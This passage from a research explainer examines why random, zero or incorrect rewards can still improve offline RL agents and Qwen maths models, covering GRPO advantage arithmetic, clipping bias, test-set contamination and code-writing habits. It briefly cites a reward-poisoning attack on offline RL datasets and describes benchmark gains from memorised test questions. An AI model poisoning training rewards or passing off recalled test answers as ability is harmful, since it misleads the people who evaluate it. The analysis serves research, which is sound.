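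This result also conflicts with the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. More varied data improve the best policy an algorithm could learn from the true reward. But they also give the learner more ways to survive, and a wrong reward may favour a bad way.

Length bias disappears when all recordings are equally long, as in the halfcheetah data, where wrong rewards gave results at best similar to copying. If the grid recordings also ran for all 20 steps, even after the agent touched lava, both routes would be worth 0 under zero rewards and nothing would favour the key. PEVI's penalty for rarely seen actions would even favour the lava. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears, so it would be half as large on a route with 400 recordings as on one with 100.

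Even the way a dataset marks the end of an episode can matter. In the theory, an ending marked as final works like a place where the agent can stay forever. Li and colleagues marked success as final in the Meta-World tasks, so a policy could stay within the data indefinitely by succeeding. Failed attempts ran out of time, and what came next was unknown. With the hopper, marking falls as final would have had the opposite effect, because the robot could then stay within the data by falling. This is one reason they deleted the falls.

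Both choices used knowledge of the task, so the endings in the zero-reward runs still contained some information about the goal. These runs are still a fair test of whether the reward numbers matter, but they can't show that an algorithm would find the right behaviour with no guidance at all. A stricter placebo condition would scramble the endings as well.

The same mechanism can work against the user. Suppose a user wants the agent to touch the lava. The negated reward is then the correct one, but PEVI trained on it still went to the key, so the apparent robustness is in this case a failure to follow the user's reward. Relabelling the recordings with a new reward may not help in such cases, because the agent is still limited to the policies that the constraint allows.

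### Online learning and later work

The argument depends on the dataset being fixed. An agent that learns online can walk into the lava, collect the point that a negated reward offers and learn to do it again. An online reward therefore has to correctly rank everything the agent might try, while an offline reward only has to rank the policies that stay within the data. Language models trained with RLVR write new answers during training, so this theory doesn't explain why random rewards can improve them.

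The survival instinct also differs from the survival bonus in a constant positive reward. If the constant is negative, the reward becomes a reason to end the episode early. An algorithm with a low enough floor would avoid early endings in both cases, because it values the unknown below any total it could collect by surviving.

The theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, and even with the true reward, ATAC and PSPI did worse than copying on several Meta-World tasks. Li and colleagues also didn't test image data or algorithms that learn a model of their environment, although their proofs cover some such algorithms.

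Later researchers have mostly responded by changing their datasets. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, for example, relies mainly on recordings of an agent exploring without a task reward. Under the theory, such varied data should have little positive bias because it offers many ways to survive.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an attack that alters the rewards in a dataset is effective in various learning scenarios, which suggests that the robustness has a limit. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees robustness only to rewards for which the data are positively biased. Zero, random and negated rewards are three of the many possible wrong rewards, and when a dataset allows several ways to survive, an attacker can look for a reward that favours the worst of them.

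## Language models trained on random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues studied random rewards in language models, where the survival instinct doesn't apply. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. At each training step, the model answered 64 questions 16 times each. A run took about a day on eight processors. The headline scores are for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, after 300 training steps.

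### What GRPO does with a coin flip

GRPO turns each reward r into an *advantage*, which compares an answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger this effect.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and coin flips give a reward of 1 to three of the answers and 0 to the other five. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each rewarded answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each unrewarded answer gets about −0.77. The three positive advantages add up to +3.87 and the five negative ones to −3.87.

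The advantages in a group always sum to zero because the formula subtracts the mean. The coin flips don't depend on what the answers contain, so all eight answers have the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero.

Coin-flip rewards don't reinforce correct answers on average, even when most of the answers are correct, so that can't explain the result. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and three of the eight get a reward. On average, 2.25 of the rewarded answers are correct, and together they receive an advantage of about +2.9. The other 3.75 correct answers go unrewarded, and GRPO makes them less likely by giving them a combined advantage of about −2.9, which cancels the first amount. The same argument applies to any other common feature of the answers.

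Even when the expected advantage is zero, each group still pushes the model in some direction. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. It stayed flat only when the probability was zero, so the gains can't come from repeated testing or anything else that happens without updates to the model.

The run that rewarded answers at random with a probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. Only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 contain any reward, which is roughly one question per step. But the one rewarded answer in such a group gets an advantage of about 3.9, while the other 15 get −0.26 each. Lambert describes the same effect with real rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

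The Qwen model improved consistently when Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with other seeds, even though updates from random rewards should cancel out on average. They suspect that the updates are biased by GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one round of updates can change a word's probability.

### Five rewards and two stopping points

The experiment compared five ways of assigning a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the starting score of 49.4%.

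| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known solution | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a common wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 22.0 | 13.8 |

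Only the random reward is strictly a placebo. Shao and colleagues took a majority vote of 64 attempts per question before training, and that vote contains information about correctness whenever the model is usually right. Format rewards teach the model to present an answer in the format the test requires.

For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer, so the training questions changed as well as the labels. They suggest the reward may help because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so it reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. It may also work partly as a format reward, since the checking program has to find an answer before it can match it to the label. In their slides, they add that a few of the "incorrect" labels were variants of the correct answer that the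 program failed to recognise.

The results for random and format rewards depend heavily on when training stops. Between steps 150 and 300, the random-reward run gained almost 6 more points and the format-reward run lost about 8, which reversed their ranking. The placebo share of random rewards rose from 54% to 74% over the same period.

The published figures also changed between versions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's account of the first release in May 2025, gives gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards, 23.2 for majority vote, 21.2 for incorrect, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Random rewards therefore produced 64% of the gain from correct ones. The June paper reports the figures in the table and leaves the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision keeps the gains of 29.1 points for correct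 rewards and 21.4 for random, but Shao and colleagues now present clipping as the explanation. In every version, random rewards produced more than half the gain of correct ones, but a more precise share would be misleading.

### Other models and newer questions

Shao and colleagues repeated the five runs on eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and both improved clearly with every non-random reward, including the incorrect one. The other six were from Meta's Llama 3 family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 family. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and their scores barely changed with the spurious ones. Spurious rewards generally left the Llama models' scores unchanged or lowered them.

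The OLMo2 runs serve as a positive control. They used the same training questions, algorithm and test as the Qwen runs, but in them the correct reward clearly beat the random one. The setup can therefore detect the value of a correct reward, and the Qwen models themselves are at least part of the reason their results depend only weakly on the reward.

This control failed on some models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved with any reward, even the correct one. Shao and colleagues think earlier training had already produced the available gains. Comparing rewards on those models would not show how the rewards differ.

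The negative results on other model families are less certain than the positive result on Qwen, because random-reward runs can vary widely, as Mao and colleagues found on OLMo-2. A flat curve from a single run can't show that random rewards never help a model.

Newer questions also reduced the effect. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a hard high-school competition, and each year's set used here has 30 questions. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with either random or incorrect ones, so the placebo share of random rewards was 67%. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that, even with eight attempts per question, differences below about 2 points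 on such a small test may mean nothing.

Random rewards helped least on the 2025 questions, which Qwen could not have seen in training. One possible explanation is that these questions are less like the material Qwen learned from, so there is less existing knowledge for spurious rewards to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that earlier test questions were in the model's training data.

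### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues read the models' answers to find out what was different about Qwen. Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself.

For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. When asked to convert 999 to base six, it wrote a sensible program but predicted 4323 instead of 4343. When the researchers reworded that question as a story about counting objects, the model used no code and got it right.

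Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. The June paper gives two figures for answers without code, 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in one of its tables. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

Training made the model use code more often. With most rewards, the frequency of code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose at first and then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

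Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before training and at step 150. Converting their percentages into numbers of questions shows where each run's improvement came from:

| How the model answered, before → after | Correct reward | Incorrect reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | +14 | +28 | −9 |
| Code → words | +32 | +4 | +7 |
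| Words → code | +36 | +71 | +64 |
| Words → words | +62 | +18 | +16 |
| Net extra correct answers | +144 | +121 | +78 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 extra correct answers came from questions on which the model switched from words to code. It did slightly worse on questions it answered in code both before and after training. With correct rewards, only 36 of the 144 extra correct answers came from questions on which the model switched from words to code, and the largest share came from questions it answered in words both before and after training. The two runs therefore seem to have improved for partly different reasons.

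The table is not proof that code caused the improvement, because the groups depend on how the model answered after training, and they differed from the start. In the random-reward run, the model's starting accuracy was 45.5% on questions it kept answering in words and 23.9% on questions it switched to answering in code, so the first group was probably easier.

### Forcing and penalising code

Changing the amount of code directly gives better evidence about cause. Shao and colleagues made the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%, without any training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 24.2 points.

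The same sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. When training improved this model, nearly 94% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. A model does better when it uses the method it is good at, which for some models is reasoning in words instead of code.

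Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score is very sensitive to prompts, even irrelevant ones, so some of the 15.0 points it gained in the prompt experiment may have nothing to do with Python. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and trained the models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, and both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt. Other models improved little.

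These two experiments suggest that more code is enough to produce a large gain on the Qwen2.5-Math models. To find out whether it is also necessary, Shao and colleagues combined the original rewards with a ban, so that an answer earned a reward only if it met the original condition and contained no "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied:

- The format reward stopped helping, as the code explanation predicts.
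- The incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Its gains on harder tests shrank but did not disappear.
- The correct reward still worked.

So the incorrect reward must be able to improve the model in some way that doesn't involve code, possibly by reducing repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves, but tend not to when their answers include code. Rewarding any answer, correct or not, in which no string appeared more than ten times also raised both models' scores.

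Banning code also helped a model that is bad at it. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 trained to follow instructions, wrote code in 98.0% of its answers. Those answers were 21.0% accurate, while its few answers in words were 40.0% accurate. The format reward and the incorrect reward each made the model worse when used alone. Adding the ban led to gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 points with the incorrect reward. A researcher who tested only the incorrect reward combined with the ban could easily have credited the gain to the incorrect labels.

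Shao and colleagues did not report the most relevant run, which would have combined random rewards with the ban on code. Their claim that random rewards work through code therefore rests on the rise in code frequency, the questions on which the model switched to code, and the gains from encouraging code by other means. This is good evidence that code contributed, but it doesn't show how much. The code experiments also don't explain why random rewards would make code more common, since a random reward is as likely to penalise code as to reward it.

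In the 2026 conference version, Shao and colleagues take a firmer view, writing that large gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements". The prompt result supports this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since a single sentence in the prompt raised its score by 15.0 points without changing the model. But the correct reward had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 and produced large gains on questions answered in words, which suggests that it did more than bring out a habit of writing code.

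### Training on majority votes or a single example

These results also cast doubt on claims that certain methods need very little supervision, because researchers had tested many of those methods mainly or only on Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a model's score by 21.4 points, a similar gain from a new reward is weak evidence that the reward is informative.

One such method is test-time reinforcement learning. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each test question several times, and its most frequent answer serves as the label for computing rewards. The model trains on the test questions but does not see their solutions. Shao and colleagues ran the published code with its original settings on ten models. The Qwen models improved strongly, but few of the others did.

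Despite that result, the majority vote is an informative reward when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The original tests of the method also included several Llama models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested the method on two models and three sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B gained 21.3, 0.3 and 28.4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.7, 0.0 and 23.2. Both models had started below 2% on the second set. The paper concludes that the gains are large only when the model already suits the task. On this evidence, a model's existing ability on the task matters more than which company made it.

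Another method is to train on a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 79.2%, slightly above the 78.6% it reached with 1,209 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 40.8% to 45.8% with the one problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209.

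Their experiments on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.0%, include something close to a placebo. They either changed the answer that earned the reward or removed the reward and kept only the entropy term, a part of the training objective that encourages varied output.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Rewarded answer 12.8 (the dataset's label) | 74.8 |
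| Rewarded answer 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4 |
| Rewarded answer 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 |
| Rewarded answer 929725 (absurd) | 64.4 |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4 |
| All training terms removed | 39.8 |

The entropy term alone produced 27.4 of the 38.8 points gained with the dataset's label, a placebo share of about 71%. Rewarding the absurd answer had much the same effect, presumably because the model never gave that answer and so never earned a reward. Rewarding the plausible wrong answer was worse than giving no reward, so it did matter which answer was rewarded. The last row is 3.8 points above the starting score, perhaps because Wang and colleagues report the best saved version from each run.

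When Shao and colleagues tried the same sail problem on other model families, it often produced no gain. Their test was not entirely fair to the method, because they left out the entropy term and used one problem for every model, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models may need different problems. The change of setup mattered even within the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8%, while Wang and colleagues' trained model scored 71.2%.

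Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families and comparing them with random and format rewards. Both checks are necessary because testing a second family may show that a gain isn't general, but only comparing rewards on the same model can show how much of the gain depends on the reward. Interconnects adds that academic experiments of this kind use far less computing power than leading laboratories use for reinforcement learning. Even if small runs mostly bring out abilities a model already has, much larger runs may still teach it new ones.

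## Competing explanations of the gains from random rewards

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the gains from random rewards: a bias in the training algorithm, memorised test questions, the model's strength, and a readiness to improve that its current score doesn't show.

Although random updates cancel on average, the average score can still change. Suppose a model scores 20%, and one random update would take it to 80% while the opposite update would take it to 5%. The two updates cancel, but the average score after them is 42.5%. For any measure f that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, Mao and colleagues show that the average change after one update is roughly

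(η² / 2) · tr(H C),

where η is the step size, H is the curvature of f, C describes how widely the random updates scatter in each direction, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix product. The result can be positive or negative. A gain is therefore mathematically possible, but the formula doesn't explain why Qwen in particular improved.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected GRPO's clipping rule. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO maximises

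min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. When an answer has a positive advantage, raising a token's probability by more than 20% adds nothing to this objective. A token with a probability of 0.02 can therefore rise only to 0.024 before the incentive disappears. A token at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so it is in effect uncapped. The same is true of every token above about 0.83.

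*Reasoning or Memorization?* shows how clipping could create a bias when rewards are random. Between the two limits, upward and downward pushes cancel. If a token's probability rises above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes but not the downward ones, so training tends to bring it back down. The reverse happens below the lower limit. A token at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 but can never exceed its upper one, so any correction it gets is upward. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B often meant code.

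Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains by switching it off, and the results varied widely between runs. According to Mao and colleagues, unclipped runs occasionally reached high scores. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same dataset several times with clipping and several times without. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

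For these settings, Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary push from the rewards is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to be a useful signal. The sizes alone don't justify that conclusion, and the runs without clipping are better evidence. The ordinary push has a random direction, whereas a clipping bias could keep pointing the same way. After about 17², or 290, updates, a steady push typically adds up to more than random pushes 17 times as large.

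Mao and colleagues report similar evidence. Clipping never came into effect in 30 of their random-reward runs, yet five of those runs gained more than 10 points, including one that rose from 16.0% to 85.5%.

A model can improve without clipping, but clipping may still make training more stable. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, on random rewards without clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the updates became too large around step 150. Clipping also affected *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping steadily reduced entropy, while training without it raised entropy. But accuracy sometimes improved as entropy rose and sometimes stalled as it fell, so lowering entropy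 doesn't reliably make a model more accurate.

### Memorised test questions

Contamination offers a simpler reason why Qwen improved and Llama didn't: almost any training might prompt Qwen to recall solutions it had already seen.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by giving models only the first part of each question. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From that fragment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question. The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly from its first 60%.

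| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

With 40% of each MATH-500 question missing, Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that many of the questions were in Qwen's training data. It also fits the AIME results, where random rewards helped much more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones.

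Showing that Qwen remembers the test doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing out those memories. For that, *Reasoning or Memorization?* used a program to generate new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. The answers were often long decimals that the model could rarely match exactly, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

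where a is the model's answer and b the true one. (The original adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 100.4 to a problem whose solution is 100 would get about 0.8. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, eventually scoring higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Any improvement from random or incorrect rewards was small on 5-step problems and faded on 10-step ones.

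The paper treats this result as ruling out mathematical strength as the explanation. But besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in being bare calculations, which Qwen gets worse at as the number of steps grows. If random rewards help only on problems that a model already does well, they should also fail on long calculations. The experiment shows that random rewards can't replace correct ones on this task, but it doesn't isolate memory as the reason.

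Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which earlier researchers described as a store of facts, recovered far more than copying the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Recovery remained high through layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They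 also report that strengthening or weakening particular units in this circuit raises or lowers performance on contaminated questions.

These experiments are better evidence of where the change happens than of what it is. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve by writing code would also meet that definition. The Llama comparison is also hard to interpret because spurious rewards generally don't improve Llama, so there is little gain for the copied activations to recover.

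MinervaMath also complicates the contamination explanation. Yan and colleagues chose it, along with MATH-500, to study contamination because its score changed so much under spurious rewards, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the 60% test. Either the model remembers the solutions without remembering the wording of the questions, or random rewards can produce large gains in some other way. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was learning the answer format or using abilities it already had.

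### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose a model gives G answers to a question and n of them are correct. If we subtract the group's average reward from each reward, a perfect checker gives the correct answers a combined push of n(1 − n/G). Random rewards give them some other amount, and the shortfall is the "damage" in this *reward-misalignment* model. With fair coin flips,

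average damage = n(G − n) / G,
variance of damage = n(G − n) / (4G).

With 8 correct answers out of 16, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct answers, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that training runs fluctuate less when a model starts near 70% accuracy than near 50%.

But the average damage exactly equals the push that a perfect checker would have given, because coin flips give correct answers no push on average. A strong model loses less only because it would have gained less from correct rewards. The formula is also symmetrical, so the average damage is the same for a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues also separate the two kinds of error and show that, when most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct answers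 than from rewarding wrong ones. This may explain why random rewards are less dangerous for strong models, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

Their experiments offer some support for a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved on MATH-500 with clipping too, although Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models generally stayed flat or got worse. When the training questions were harder problems from past AIME competitions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B made steady early gains, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much improvement.

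This weakens the claim that only Qwen2.5-Math can benefit, but it doesn't rule out contamination. QwQ is another Alibaba model, and Chen and colleagues write that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B show contamination on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a more useful comparison. It may also be contaminated, but it gained less than the larger model, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough. In the original experiments, the smaller model did improve with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps.

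Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the training algorithms and flaws in evaluation.

### What the starting model brings

Mao and colleagues compared two saved versions (checkpoints) of OLMo-2. The later checkpoint comes from mid-training, when developers add more carefully chosen and task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, without clipping, so that neither clipping nor the quality of the training answers could explain a difference between them. They repeated this 16 times and tested the models on 200 new problems.

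| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, training rewarded exactly the same wrong answers and left the same right answers unrewarded for both checkpoints, so the reward-misalignment model can't explain why the later one gained more. Memorised questions are also an unlikely explanation, because a program generated the problems from templates. The later checkpoint may still have trained on the skill, since OLMo-2's mid-training data include similar school-level problems.

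The evidence that the later checkpoint reliably improves more is weaker than the averages suggest, and weaker than the evidence that its score changes more in either direction. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, up or down, when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's responses. For the gap between 2.9 and 13.7 points, the later checkpoint did better in 11 of 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.21 before correction). A different calculation, based on the uncertainty in the mean, puts the 10.7-point gap between 3.3 and 19.0 points.

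The measured gains also depend on the scoring program. Some models answered a question, then invented another and answered that too, so the program could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after a new "Question:" marker, the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the later one's barely changed, at 14.5%. With this scoring, the later checkpoint still improved after training on its own responses, reaching 39.3% on average, slightly below the earlier one's starting score. Part of the later checkpoint's gain may therefore come from recovering skills that its way of answering had hidden.

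To describe differences like these, Mao and colleagues define a model's *reachability* as the highest average score that a permitted set of training methods can produce within a fixed budget. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in reachability. Two early OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55.0%. If the permitted methods are those that use no information about correctness, the average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on how much the model could improve. Reachability measures a model's potential but doesn't identify what inside the model creates it.

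### Average runs and best runs

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on their own answers. For each one they ran eight trials with random rewards and four with correct rewards. These are the results for five of them, again on arithmetic word problems:

| Checkpoint | Start | Random, mean | Random, best | Correct, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 82.0% |
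| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% | 99.4% |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | 22.5% | 82.0% | 99.3% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | 13.8% | 23.5% | 99.4% |

At 38 billion tokens, the placebo share is 78% when calculated from the best random run and 2% when calculated from the mean. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the random runs also included a small extra term in the training objective. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

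Many gains were also temporary. Of the 96 random-reward runs that started from a mid-training checkpoint, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. In a separate trial, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. One run reached 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 3.0%.

Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about correctness into the experiment. Mao and colleagues show that a choice among eight runs conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At 38 billion tokens, even that little information is enough to pick the run that finished at 82% over one that finished at 0%.

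Some average scores did rise on problems the models couldn't have memorised. Late in the mid-training of the newer OLMo-3, random rewards raised the mean score on the same arithmetic problems from 30.0% to 47.7%, and four of eight runs gained more than 10 points. On questions about invented people and cities, OLMo-2's average at 50 billion tokens fell from 46.5% to 39.4%, although its best run reached 81.0%.

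### Training on meaningless prompts

Random rewards remove correctness from the training signal, but a prompt still contains information about the task. Mao and colleagues varied that information using the OLMo-2 checkpoint at 50 billion tokens, whose score started at 20.5%. In some prompts, they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, but replaced the question with random tokens. Other prompts were entirely random tokens. The test questions were always real arithmetic problems.

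| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real question | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Meaningless questions could still lead to a score of 68.5% with the instruction, while no run without it finished above 23.0%. However, the mean was lower with the instruction than without it, so these results don't show that the instruction makes random rewards helpful. The instruction clearly made training more volatile. Half of the 32 runs with it moved more than 10 points up or down, compared with none of the runs without it, and this difference remains significant after correction for all 290 exploratory tests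 in the study. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the prompts without it also left out digits and words such as "math" and "answer".

Other models gave similar results. With the instruction and random tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's best run rose from 25.5% to 64.0%, while its average fell to 16.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.6 points on average, and its best score was 91.5%.

Mao and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues that changed the prompts but kept them meaningful. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

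### Which explanations are compatible

Clipping and contamination can combine to produce the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that clipping strengthens memorised answers because they have high probabilities. In the 10-step arithmetic problems, where a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the bias towards likely answers largely disappears. The recall and code explanations may also overlap. When Qwen answered shortened test questions, some of its solutions contained Python, so part of its apparent preference for code could be memory of solutions written in code.

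Contamination also fits with reachability, since a model that has stored an answer but rarely gives it can improve without being told what is correct. The results on new problems conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no reliable gain, and Mao and colleagues found occasional large gains among many losses. Memorisation may therefore explain why Qwen's gains on MATH-500 were so consistent, even though random rewards can sometimes help without it.

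The effect of clipping on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is still disputed. Shao and colleagues got consistent gains with clipping. Chen and colleagues followed their settings but used a different prompt, and some of their clipped runs declined. The prompt could matter because this model's score is so sensitive to prompts. It is also unclear how much a model's current accuracy matters. The two OLMo-2 checkpoints responded differently to identical answers, but Mao and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the reward-misalignment model, which concerns models training on their own answers.

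*Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A more decisive experiment would train the same starting model many times, with and without clipping, and test each trained model on MATH-500 and on new problems of the same kind and difficulty.

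## Gains that come from answer format and from weak baselines

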